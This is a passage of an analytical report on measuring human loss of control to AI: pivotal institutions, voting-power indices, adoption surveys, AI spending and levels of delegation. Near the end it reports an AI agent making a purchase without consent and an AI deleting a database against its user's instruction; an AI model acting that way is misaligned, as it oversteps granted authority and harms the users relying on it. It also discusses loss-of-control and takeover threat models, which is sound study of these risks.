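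In the model, complementary inputs also make negative shocks worse and positive ones less valuable, since doubling the electricity supply is not much use without more of everything else. So AI that makes an essential industry more productive may raise total output by less than the industry's size suggests, while a failure of that AI could reduce it by more. This is a reason for extra caution in those industries, but a company deciding whether to adopt AI would probably consider its own savings and not the risk to the economy.

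This approach has two weaknesses as a test for pivotal institutions. First, how easily buyers can switch depends on how long they have. Studies that Baqaee and Farhi cite find almost no substitution between some inputs over a business cycle, but a country that cannot replace an electricity supplier this winter might be able to in ten years. Second, the model assumes an efficient, competitive economy in which no firm can set its own prices, but many of the companies that seem most likely to be pivotal can do so.

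### How hard an institution is to replace

After years of argument about which banks were too big to fail, regulators had to turn these ideas into a list of banks that must hold extra capital. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for bank supervision, sets out the method in *Global systemically important banks*. It compares banks in five categories, each worth 20% of the total score. The table adds comparable questions for institutions that use AI. These questions are inferences, and no regulator asks them in this form.

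| Category | What the Basel Committee measures | A comparable question about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, such as loans and investments | What share of the decisions in its field does the institution make? |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts outside the home country | How many people do its decisions affect in countries that cannot regulate it? |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on and debts to other financial institutions, and securities outstanding | How many other institutions act on its decisions automatically? |
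| Substitutability | Assets held for clients, payments, underwriting and trading volume | How long would its users need to move elsewhere? |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, hard-to-value assets and securities held for trading or sale | Could outsiders understand its work well enough to take over? |

For each measure, a bank's score is its share of the total for all the banks in the sample, multiplied by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the total gets 300 points. The committee averages the scores within each category, though it weights the substitutability measures unequally, and then averages the five categories. A bank that scores above 130 goes on the list, so an average share of just over 1.3% is enough. According to Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment*, the 2025 list had 29 banks.

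The committee measures how much damage a bank's failure would do and deliberately ignores how likely the bank is to fail. It would be similarly useful to assess whether an institution is pivotal separately from how deeply it has integrated AI. For example, a central bank is pivotal even if its staff don't use AI, and a café run entirely by AI is not. Each assessment is easier to check if the two aren't combined into a single score.

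In 2013 the committee found that the substitutability category was having more influence than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody (the safekeeping of other people's assets), so it capped that category at 500 points. Without the cap, a bank that did 20% of the world's business in every activity in this category, and nothing that counts in the others, would have a category score of 2,000 and an overall score of 400, about three times the cutoff. With the cap, its overall score would be 100 and it would not make the list. Supervisors can still add a bank by judgement, but only in exceptional cases. A list of pivotal institutions for AI should not copy this cap, because its main purpose would be to identify institutions that nobody can replace.

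The list also covers only banks, so a company that supplied a vital piece of software to all 29 would have no score. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 showed how much such a supplier can matter. CrowdStrike is a cybersecurity company whose software runs on its customers' computers. On 18 July it sent out a faulty update that grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and left customers unable to use banking or healthcare services (Insurance Journal, 2024).

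According to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), the faulty CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributed the wide disruption to CrowdStrike's use by organisations that run many critical services. A survey of computers would have made CrowdStrike look minor, and a survey of airlines would have covered aircraft and staff before antivirus software. Identifying CrowdStrike as pivotal in advance would have required tracing what each critical service could not run without.

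The outage is an imperfect model for gradual disempowerment, though. People noticed it at once and wanted to end it. Hundreds of Microsoft engineers worked with customers to restore services, and rival cloud providers shared information. If an AI supplier's product worked smoothly for years while its customers forgot how to manage without it, no sudden failure would alert them to their dependence. CrowdStrike also had no say over where an airline flew or what it charged, even though it could stop the airline's flights by accident.

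### Decision power

Voting theory comes closer to measuring control. A person with more votes often has more power, but not in proportion. The Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose devised in 1946 and John Banzhaf reintroduced in 1965, measures how often a voter's support decides whether a coalition wins. Moravian University's *Calculating Power* calculates the index by listing every coalition with enough votes to win and counting, for each voter, how many of those coalitions would lose without that voter. Each voter's count is then divided by the total for all voters.

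*Power in Weighted Voting Systems* (Brodie, 2011) uses a well-known example with three voters. Suppose they are shareholders who hold 50, 49 and 1 of a company's 100 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. Three coalitions can win.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Who is critical |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 49 | 99 | Both |
| 50 and 1 | 51 | Both |
| 50, 49 and 1 | 100 | Only the holder of 50 |

The largest shareholder is critical three times and each of the others once, so their shares of power are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The shareholder with 1% of the votes has as much power as the one with 49%, because either can give the largest shareholder a majority and the two cannot win without the largest shareholder.

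A voter can also have a substantial share of the votes but no power. Princeton's *Voting and Social Choice* gives an example in which three voters have 26 votes each, a fourth has 22, and the quota is again 51. Any two of the larger voters can win together with 52 votes, so they do not need the fourth. The fourth voter and one larger voter have only 48 votes, which is too few to win. The fourth voter therefore never changes the outcome, despite having 22% of the votes.

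This case also shows how AI could gain control of a body without replacing most of its members. Suppose two of the three larger voters follow the same AI system's recommendations on every vote. Together they have 52 votes, so the system's recommendation always wins, however the other two vote. A survey would show that half the members used AI for their votes. It would show the same figure if the smallest voter and one larger voter had followed the system instead, but then the recommendation would need another member's support to win.

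The Banzhaf index is sensitive to the rules. If the quota in the shareholder example rises from 51 to 52, the shareholder with one vote can no longer bring any coalition up to the quota and falls from 1/5 of the power to none, while the other two have half each. The choice of index matters less in this example. The Shapley–Shubik index, another common measure, is based on every possible order in which voters could join a coalition one at a time. A voter's power is the share of those orders in which that voter brings the coalition up to the quota. With the original quota of 51, the shareholders have 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 of the power, so the two smaller ones are again equal.

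A bigger limitation is that the Banzhaf index treats every coalition as equally likely. If the two largest shareholders always vote together, the third will never decide anything. The index also leaves out whoever writes the proposals, because it counts only votes. An AI system that drafts every option put before a board might shape its decisions more than any director. Finally, the index measures power only within the body. Members of a golf club committee and of a central bank's board could have identical scores, so someone still has to judge how much each body's decisions matter to everyone else.

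### Which settings researchers single out

Researchers who study loss of control over AI have also listed where failures would be most serious. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works on the risks of advanced AI and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. They kept the 12 whose economic damage they could estimate and plotted them by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm would be to stop.

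Eight of the 12 scenarios fall in a middle band that Stix and colleagues call bounded loss of control, where the damage is great but people can eventually contain it. These eight are two failures of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics, and one case each of war, cyberattack, economic disruption and human manipulation. The other four involve human extinction. The damage estimates for the 12 scenarios run from about $30 billion to $550 trillion. All are above the middle band's lower limit of $1.4 billion, which Stix and colleagues adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events.

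The plot is less informative than it looks. Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both axes, so any scenario plotted as severe is also plotted as persistent. The plot can't show a change that costs little money but is almost impossible to reverse, and relative disempowerment might be such a change. The researchers also suggest that extinction may be over-represented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate. Most importantly, they say in a footnote that human disempowerment is outside the report's scope because it is too uncertain for their method. Gradual disempowerment's absence from the plot is therefore no evidence that it is unlikely or that researchers think it unimportant.

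Stix and colleagues identify three high-stakes settings: critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. A malfunction in these settings would do severe harm, and it could spread before anyone could respond because the settings are complex and leave little time to act. They also consider what the AI is used for. For example, an army takes a greater risk when it uses AI to choose targets than when it uses AI to transcribe old documents.

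Their evidence for choosing these three is fairly thin. The cases for infrastructure and the military each rest on two of the 12 scenarios, and three of those four scenarios come from a single 2025 publication by Kalra and Boudreaux. AI research is on the list because companies and researchers increasingly worry about it, not because it stood out among the plotted scenarios. Still, all three are plausible on other grounds. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about soldiers who can refuse orders supports including the military. A similar argument supports including AI research, since staff at AI companies can restrain their employers only while the companies need them.

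The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, gives a similar list of critical environments: energy grids, financial systems, and digital infrastructure such as cloud computing. It also covers what an AI system can access and what it is allowed to do there. Charlotte Stix helped write the report, so the overlap is not quite independent confirmation. Stix and colleagues do not name finance among their three settings, though some official definitions of critical infrastructure include banks.

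Bengio and colleagues apply this list to active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. In a footnote, they distinguish this from passive loss of control, in which broad adoption makes people rely too heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions. Gradual disempowerment is much closer to the passive kind, but the report connects critical environments with the active kind and does not address whether passive loss of control could happen in just a few critical places. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control (2025)* is somewhat closer to this question, since it describes people deliberately putting AI in charge of particular critical systems and then losing control of those systems. However, its case studies concern control systems with an AI component, not the loss of control over advanced AI in general.

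Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, classes gradual disempowerment as "accidental" loss of control, which arises from the way systems fit together and not from an AI trying to gain power. Gruetzemacher also asks what people would have to shut off to stop an AI system that was out of control, and lists data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power supplies. Whoever runs these would be pivotal in an emergency, even if they made no important decisions at other times. If AI came to run the power grid as well, people might no longer be able to cut the power themselves.

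For accidental cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when share prices plunge. These work only if the trouble ends once the connection is broken. That may be true of trading programs that set each other off, but it is doubtful for a society that has forgotten how to manage without AI, which is one of Gruetzemacher's examples. Switching off the AI in a power station does not bring back the engineers who used to run it. It is also unclear what would trip the breaker, since conditions might worsen only slightly from one day to the next.

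### Why effects on output do not measure control

Gabaix, Hulten, and Baqaee and Farhi all measure how much production changes when a producer does better or worse. An institution's control depends on how much changes when it keeps working but makes different choices. A grid operator could ruin a country by stopping, but it has few choices to make in normal operation because engineering and regulation settle most of them. A constitutional court could close for a month with hardly any effect on GDP, but it could change who governs the country by annulling an election.

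Production could also rise quickly and steadily while people lost control, as in relative disempowerment. Gabaix's formula would then correctly show low volatility, and Hulten's would correctly show healthy productivity growth. An official who used these results to check on human influence would wrongly conclude that people were still in control.

An institution's effect on output is still some evidence of its power. Dockworkers can win concessions because a port strike is expensive, and a company that could shut down hospitals might be able to extract concessions from a government. But a threat requires someone willing and able to make it. CrowdStrike caused enormous disruption and gained no influence from it. The damage an institution could do by stopping is therefore better evidence of the leverage it might have than of the leverage it uses, and it is a poor measure of power that comes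 from law or force.

A better way to draw up the list is to start with a human check and ask whose decisions could defeat it. For the tax base, these are the companies that would receive the profits from AI and the officials and legislators who would decide how to tax those profits. Sales figures are useful here because the issue is where a government gets its money. For soldiers' refusal to obey orders, the relevant facts are which units could hold the capital and who commands them, so sales figures don't help. For the selection of news, it matters how quickly readers could switch platforms.

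The alternatives to an institution also need checking. Two banks may compete for customers but use the same AI system to decide who can borrow. If one bank turns down a household, the other probably will too, and the system's supplier might be pivotal even if neither bank is.

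## What average adoption figures show and hide

National adoption statistics are the natural place to look for how much AI the pivotal institutions use, but they disagree widely. At the end of 2025, three US surveys gave rates of 18%, 41% and 78%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the three and concludes that they differ mainly because they count different things.

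### What the surveys count

The 18% comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to the *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the bureau selects about 1.2 million businesses a year, divides them into six panels, and surveys one panel every two weeks, so each business receives the survey once every 12 weeks. Answering is voluntary. The published rate counts every firm equally, so a bakery with three staff affects it as much as Walmart does.

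The 41% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks individuals whether they use generative AI, such as chatbots, for their work. The 78% comes from the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which asks senior executives about their firms and weights each firm by its number of employees. So 78% is the share of the workforce whose employer uses AI somewhere, including people who don't use it themselves. Allen calls this figure a good upper bound on how many people have access to AI tools at work.

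| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Rate | What each answer counts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, December 2025 | Businesses of all sizes | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% | Every firm equally |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Individuals | Generative AI at work | 41% | Every worker equally |
| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | Senior executives | Any AI at the firm | 78% | Firms by number of employees |

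Even specialists sometimes drop the weighting when they quote these numbers. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the Atlanta Fed, write in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* that 78% of US firms use AI. Taken literally, that would mean AI had reached more than four times as many firms as the Census Bureau found.

### How much does weighting explain?

Weighting by employees raises the adoption rate because large firms use AI more and employ most of the workforce. Allen reports that firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but 56.2% of employment. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms and 26.6% of employment.

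AI use was already concentrated in larger firms before chatbots. *A.I. Adoption in America* (McElheran, 2024) used a 2018 survey of 850,000 firms and found that fewer than 6% used any of five AI-related technologies, such as machine vision. Weighted by employment, the rate was just over 18%, and most very large firms used at least one of the technologies.

Applying both methods to the same answers is the cleanest test of weighting. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) does this with extra AI questions that the Census Bureau added to its survey between November 2025 and February 2026. It reports that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. Weighting therefore accounts for about 14 points of the 60-point gap between the Census and Atlanta Fed figures.

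John Haltiwanger, one of Bonney's co-authors, thinks the make-up of the samples explains much of the remaining gap. In *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), a Richmond Fed interview, he says the Census data give rates of 50% to 70% for larger firms in industries that use a lot of AI. The Fed surveys found similar rates. Atlanta's has about 1,000 respondents, and a similar survey of finance chiefs, which found 58%, has 750. If their samples lean towards such firms, they will report higher rates than a survey of the whole economy.

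But this can't fully explain the 78%. Bonney and colleagues single out very large firms in information, professional services and finance for heavy use, and find rates of 50% to 60% among them, or 60% to 70% weighted by employment. If no group in the Census data is much above 70%, no weighting of the groups can produce 78%, so similar firms must be giving different answers to the two surveys.

Wording is one likely reason. Allen notes that the Census Bureau originally designed its question to pick up significant use, and that firms may still understand it that way. Executives may also feel pressure to report AI use because it makes them look efficient. Some people who fill in the Census form may not know whether the rest of the firm uses AI. About 10% to 11% of respondents chose "do not know" in late 2025. Even if all of those firms used AI, the Census rate would rise only to about 29%.

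In the extra Census questions, the measured adoption rate depended on whether the question was about the firm or its workers. The rate was 18% when the bureau asked whether the firm used AI in a business function, and 23% when it asked whether workers used AI in their tasks. Weighted by employment, the rates were 32% and 41%.

That second figure probably matches the 41% in the survey of individuals by coincidence. The Census figure includes every employee of a firm where anyone uses AI for their work, so the two should match only if all of those employees use it. Either firms miss some of their staff's AI use or individuals overstate theirs, though the survey of individuals also covers people outside private firms.

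Nonresponse can also skew the averages. Bonney and colleagues had about 117,000 responses, a response rate of around 10%. The Census Bureau adjusts for missing answers by state, industry and size, but the largest size class it uses is "20 or more employees". A firm with 25 employees can therefore stand in for a missing firm with 250,000. If firms that like AI are more willing to answer questions about it, the adjustment will not correct for that either.

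### Two changes of wording

Until autumn 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". A factory that used AI only to write advertisements could now reasonably answer yes. The national adoption rate jumped from about 10% to about 18%.

The jump varied so much between industries that no single conversion factor can join the old series to the new one. Allen puts the increase at 10.6 percentage points in professional services, a 47% rise over the old rate, and 7.5 points in manufacturing, a 159% rise. The two questions also never ran side by side, because a federal government shutdown halted the survey for the six weeks before the change. A chart that draws one continuous line through late 2025 would show a surge in adoption that is mostly due to the change of question.

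The series can also mislead when the wording stays the same. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) returns to a chart that the investment firm Apollo published in September 2025. Adoption among firms with at least 250 employees appeared to have slipped from about 14% to 12%, which looked like the start of a decline. Under the new question, the rate for these firms was around 30% in early 2026 and 40.7% by October, so the dip was either noise or very short-lived.

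The second change came on 19 October 2026, after an executive order on terminology. The bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", explains that this means what it used to call AI, and gives a new set of examples. So far there is little sign that the new term has made firms less likely to report use. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives a national rate of 24.6% in the last survey before the change and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

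Each panel answers every 12 weeks, so it is better to compare the same panels over time. The two panels that first saw the new wording had rates of 21.8% and 22.4% in their previous survey. Their rates then rose by 2.4 and 2.6 points, much like those of other panels over the preceding months. Although this is only two surveys, the new wording does not seem to have broken the series as the 2025 change did.

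Under the broader question, adoption rose from 17.3% to 25.0% in a year. Firms' forecasts were fairly accurate. In the winter they expected the rate to reach 22% within six months, and it was 21.8% in late July.

### Reweighting the October 2026 figures

The Census Bureau's regular surveys give an adoption rate for each size of firm, so we can estimate an employment-weighted rate for a more recent date. The table combines Willison's averages for the six surveys up to 4 October 2026 with Allen's figures for how firms and jobs are distributed by firm size. The 22.6% for the smallest firms is the simple average of the rates for the four size classes below 50 employees.

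| Employees | Firms using AI | Share of all firms | Share of employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 22.6% | 95.0% | 26.6% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 0.9% | 56.2% |

To get the firm-weighted rate, we multiply each rate by the share of firms and add up the results:

$$0.950(22.6) + 0.026(27.9) + 0.015(33.5) + 0.009(40.7) \approx 23.1\%$$

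This is close to the national rates that the bureau published for the same six surveys, which average 23.3%. The employment-weighted rate uses the last column instead:

$$0.266(22.6) + 0.076(27.9) + 0.097(33.5) + 0.562(40.7) \approx 34\%$$

Firms with 250 or more employees contribute 0.4 percentage points to the firm-weighted adoption rate and 22.9 to the employment-weighted rate. If adoption among these firms rose from 40.7% to 100%, the firm-weighted rate would rise by only half a point, to about 23.6%, while the employment-weighted rate would double to about 68%.

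The 34% is probably too low, though, because the calculation treats all firms in the top class alike, whether they have 250 employees or a million. About 30% of firms in that class used AI in the winter, the highest rate of any class, so an average of the class rates could not have been higher than that. Yet Bonney and colleagues, who weighted each firm by its own employment, got 32%, so the biggest employers must have used AI more than the rest of their class. If the gap between the employment-weighted rate and the share of firms using AI was still 14 points in October, the true employment-weighted rate was about 37%. If the ratio between them stayed the same instead, it was about 41%.

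AI use does not always rise with firm size. In October, 23.3% of firms with one to four employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of firms with five to nine. Allen cites research that younger firms, which are often tiny, are active users. Use also varies greatly by industry. In early May 2026, the rate was 39.7% in information and about 14% in retail, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

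### Ten institutions among six million firms

The United States has about six million firms with employees. Suppose the pivotal institutions were ten companies, and all ten went from using no AI to letting AI make every decision. The firm-weighted rate would rise by

$$\frac{10}{6{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00017 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The Census Bureau publishes rates to one decimal place, and 6,000 firms would be needed to move the national rate by a tenth of a point. Weighting by employment helps only if the companies have a lot of staff. Barrero and colleagues' estimates imply about 135 million private-sector employees. Ten companies with 200,000 employees each could visibly move the employment-weighted rate, by about 1.5 points, but ten with 5,000 each could move it by only 0.04 points, even if they trained the AI systems that everyone else used.

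In reality, even the 1.5 points would not appear, because large companies of this kind have almost certainly used some AI for years and already count as users. A company that went from using AI for email to letting it write most of its code would answer yes both times, so neither form of weighting would show the change.

The ten institutions might not be among the respondents. About 2% of US firms answered the extra AI questions. The rate was higher for large firms, perhaps 5%, judging by their share of the survey's responses. If each of the ten had a 5% chance of being included, there would be about a 60% chance that none of them was. The Census Bureau also withholds any result that might identify a respondent, so an outsider could not pick out one institution's answer even if it had responded.

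The survey misses some pivotal institutions because it excludes public administration, the central bank and investment funds. Armies, police forces, courts and tax offices could all hand their work to AI without changing the adoption rate. The industry rates also leave out companies that operate in several sectors, although the national total includes them. A firm that sold goods online, ran warehouses and rented out computing power would probably be missing from the figures for all three industries.

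The survey measures how widely AI has spread among ordinary businesses. This is the right evidence for judging human checks that fail only if AI displaces people broadly, such as workers' bargaining power, but it can't rule out deep integration of AI in a few places.

### Why a yes may mean very little

The opposite mistake is to conclude that AI has taken over much of large firms' work because 41% of them use it. Allen points out that large firms are more likely to meet the "any use" threshold simply because they have more people and do more things.

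A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that each employee has a 1% chance of using AI, independently of everyone else, and that a firm answers yes if anyone there does. The chance that a firm with $n$ employees answers yes is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

This gives 4% for a firm with four employees and 92% for a firm with 250. The large firm looks like a much heavier adopter even though its staff behave the same way.

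Real firms evidently don't answer so literally. If 41% of workers use generative AI, nearly every firm with 250 employees must have at least one user, but most of these firms did not answer yes. Respondents seem to be applying a stricter standard of their own. Nobody knows exactly what it is, or whether a bank executive and a garage owner apply the same one.

Most firms that reported using AI use it in limited ways. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the survey asked about. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52%. Among firms whose workers use generative AI, 85% use it to write or edit text. Two-thirds use AI only to help with tasks that people still do.

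Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports from the same survey that 64% of the firms using AI had changed nothing about the business in order to use it. Only 15% had trained staff, and another 15% had built new workflows. Just 10% said that AI had done a task an employee used to do, and 7.1% of those said it had taken over a large number of tasks. Multiplying the last two shares by the 18% adoption rate implies that AI had taken over a large number of tasks at about 0.13% of all firms, or one in 800.

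Other countries look similar. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and reported that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years. The American data come from the same Atlanta Fed survey that produced the 78%, so the 69% is not comparable with the Census Bureau's 18%.

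Hours of use are more informative than a yes or no on whether someone uses AI, but they are still a poor measure of how much authority AI has. An executive who spends 1.5 hours a week asking a chatbot for restaurant tips would report the same figure as one who spends that time approving whatever it recommends about whom to hire and fire. AI that makes decisions without human approval, like the bank's credit-limit system, would add no hours.

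One result in Bonney and colleagues' data suggests that how deeply firms use AI matters more than whether they use it. Only 2% of firms said AI had reduced their employment. These reductions were more common at firms that used AI in many functions or had invested in changing how they operate. Once the researchers accounted for both, wider use of AI in workers' own tasks had no significant link with job cuts. This is a correlation, and firms that reorganise may be cutting jobs for other reasons. Still, it fits Haltiwanger's impression that the few firms losing jobs were making big organisational changes. The survey ended in February 2026, and a year of fast progress could have changed this pattern.

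### Where the money goes

A yes-or-no question about AI use misses large differences in how much firms spend on it. In March 2026, Barrero and colleagues asked firms how much they expected to spend on AI that year, including software, hardware, training and IT support. More than half expected to spend $200 or less per employee, while the top 10% expected to spend at least $2,800. The employment-weighted average was $2,068, more than ten times what a typical firm expected to spend.

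The researchers calculated the $2,068 average after capping the highest 1% of answers at the 99th percentile, a standard way to stop a few extreme values from dominating the result. Without the cap, the average was $3,108, and about a third of it came from the amounts by which the top 1% of answers exceeded the cap.

Payment records show even larger differences between firms. Ramp provides corporate cards and finance software, so it can see what its customers pay AI companies. The Next Web reports that in June 2026 the top 1% of these customers spent about $7,500 per employee per month, the top 10% about $611 and the median firm $11.38, the price of a cheap subscription for one person. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that spending by the top 1% fell by 9.7% in August, to $7,205. According to Fortune (2026), that group accounts for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's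 revenue from businesses.

Ramp's customers are not typical, since 50.6% of them paid for AI in April 2026 (VentureBeat, 2026), when the Census rate was about 20%. But spending across Anthropic's entire customer base is similarly concentrated. Sacra, a research firm, reports that about 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. They supplied 74% of revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the other 26%, or about $230 each.

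Some of the biggest customers presumably resell what they buy, for example by building a legal research tool on someone else's model. The end users would then be more spread out than the revenue. But such a reseller could itself be pivotal, as CrowdStrike was.

Spending is also a poor measure of change over time, because prices move. Ramp estimates that the effective price of a million tokens, the fragments of text AI companies charge for, fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. At the lower price, the same budget would buy about 70% more tokens, so a firm could spend less on AI while giving it more work.

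Counts of actual use avoid that problem. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of its business customers. Between 20 April and 22 November 2026, weekly requests to OpenAI's most advanced models rose 3.5-fold per active user, while total requests per user rose 1.4-fold. Over roughly the same months, the share of US firms using AI grew by only about a quarter, from 19.8% to 25.0%. Existing users were changing how they worked faster than new firms were adopting AI. Ramp's data are less clear, because advanced models' share of its customers' tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% by September. Requests to advanced models may also be for minor tasks, such as tidying up a memo.

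The largest companies are also not always the heaviest spenders. SemiAnalysis, which covers the chip and AI industries, estimates that the median Fortune 500 company spends less than $100 per employee a year on AI, while Meta spends $50,000 or more at list prices. Spending per employee doesn't show how much a company's AI use affects other people. A ten-person start-up could easily rank in the top 1% and affect hardly anyone outside the company. A large bank could spend very little per employee on a model that decides who gets a mortgage.

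## How to measure the authority an institution has handed to AI

Measuring how much authority an institution has handed to AI requires examining particular decisions to find out who made them and whether anyone else could have stopped them, because adoption surveys and spending records don't measure authority.

### A ladder of delegation

In the late 1970s, Tom Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of shared control between people and partly autonomous undersea vehicles. Hallsworth still finds the scale useful in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* Five levels are enough for most institutional decisions, and the table applies them to a bank that lends to small firms. These levels and the matching records are inferences from how such work usually runs, not an official standard.

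| Rung | What the AI does at the bank | Record that would place it there |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Summarises an applicant's accounts | Loan files in which staff give their own reasons |
| Recommends | Proposes a yes or a no | Proposals logged beside final decisions, which give an override rate |
| Acts after approval | Sends the offer once a loan officer agrees | Approval logs with refusals and the time spent on each case |
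| Acts subject to later review | Sends the offer at once, and staff check a sample next week | Lending limits, and the share of loans that staff review and reverse |
| Sets its own tasks | Chooses which kinds of firm to pursue and starts campaigns to reach them | Who opened each task, and whether new instructions changed what the AI did |

The step from the third rung to the fourth matters because it changes what happens when people do nothing. On the third rung, the bank makes no loan if a busy loan officer ignores the request for approval, but on the fourth, the loan stands even if the officer never reviews it.

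People may still be in control at the top rung. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, and separates higher-level goals from the lower-level ones that serve them. A bank's board could let AI choose every task and remain in control if the board still set the bank's overall aims and could change them. The most useful evidence would be a case where the board changed those aims and the AI's choice of tasks changed too.

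Most institutions, and the people in them, will be on several rungs at once. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who lets an AI agent write all his code without approving each step. But when the agent reviews colleagues' work on his behalf, he checks each review before it goes out. A single rating for Nuro would hide this difference, so it makes more sense to rate each kind of decision separately.

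The ladder also doesn't measure how hard authority would be to take back. The best evidence is a drill in which the institution switches the AI off and times how long it takes to return to human operation. Suppose an insurer's AI settles 10,000 claims a day and the remaining staff can settle 500. The insurer could revoke the AI's authority in a minute, but 47,500 claims would be waiting after five working days. Even an AI that only makes recommendations could be this hard to remove if the staff no longer knew how to reach a decision without it.

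### Access and permissions

An institution's own account of what its AI does may put it on the wrong rung. Stix and colleagues provide a way to check that account. They look at the deployment context, meaning where an institution uses AI and for what, and at the AI system's affordances and permissions. Affordances are the resources and opportunities that let the system affect the world, such as an email account or the ability to run code. Permissions are the actions the system is authorized to take with those affordances. For example, a system might have access to a social media site and permission to read posts but not to publish them. Permission to publish would be useless without access to the site.

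Stix and colleagues designed this scheme to reduce risk. For each affordance, they advise asking whether the task requires it and what else the AI could do with it, then granting as few permissions as the task allows, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. The same list of affordances could also be used to measure how much authority an institution has handed over. If an AI system meant to summarise loan files can also send payments, the bank has handed over more authority than the job requires, even if the AI has never sent one.

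*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) describes a company that limited its AI in roughly this way. A language model summarises and sorts customers' questions, but a simpler program sends the replies, giving the same answer to everyone who asks the same kind of question. The company chose this design because it couldn't predict exactly what the language model would write.

What an AI system can access is better evidence of its authority than the instructions it has been given. Stix and colleagues mention a user who asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest option for a purchase. Operator bought the item without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to get consent first. In another case, an AI system deleted a database after its user had told it not to change the code. Both users thought they had kept the final decision, but the systems had enough access to act without them.

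Institutions may find it hard to keep an AI's access narrow. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to widen it, since every restriction makes the AI less useful. They suggest reviewing the limits at set intervals, which would also produce a record of how an institution's delegation to AI changes.

### Do human approvers catch mistakes?

The third rung is based on the assumption that the person who approves a decision would stop a bad one. Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount contrary evidence, gives reason to doubt this.

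*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better when the suggestion was wrong, but they still rated only 45.5% of those mammograms correctly, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

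Training in AI may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which AI-trained doctors could choose whether to consult a language model. One group got error-free advice, and the other got some advice that was wrong. According to Patel, who writes a newsletter on medical innovation, the first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second scored about 14 percentage points lower.

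Both experiments compare bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. Good advice probably raised the scores in the comparison, so the drop overstates how much worse people do with a faulty AI than they would alone. Still, it is hard to believe that radiologists working alone would get only a fifth of their ratings right.

Other evidence is more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification, saw AI advice that contradicted it, and could then change their answer. Members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice. Committing to an answer before seeing the advice may have protected them from following it when it was wrong. The experiment did not test whether people overlook problems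 that an AI system fails to mention.

The choice of participants also seems to affect whether a study finds automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, who have a reason to finish quickly. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three others with experts and realistic tasks found only weak evidence of bias.

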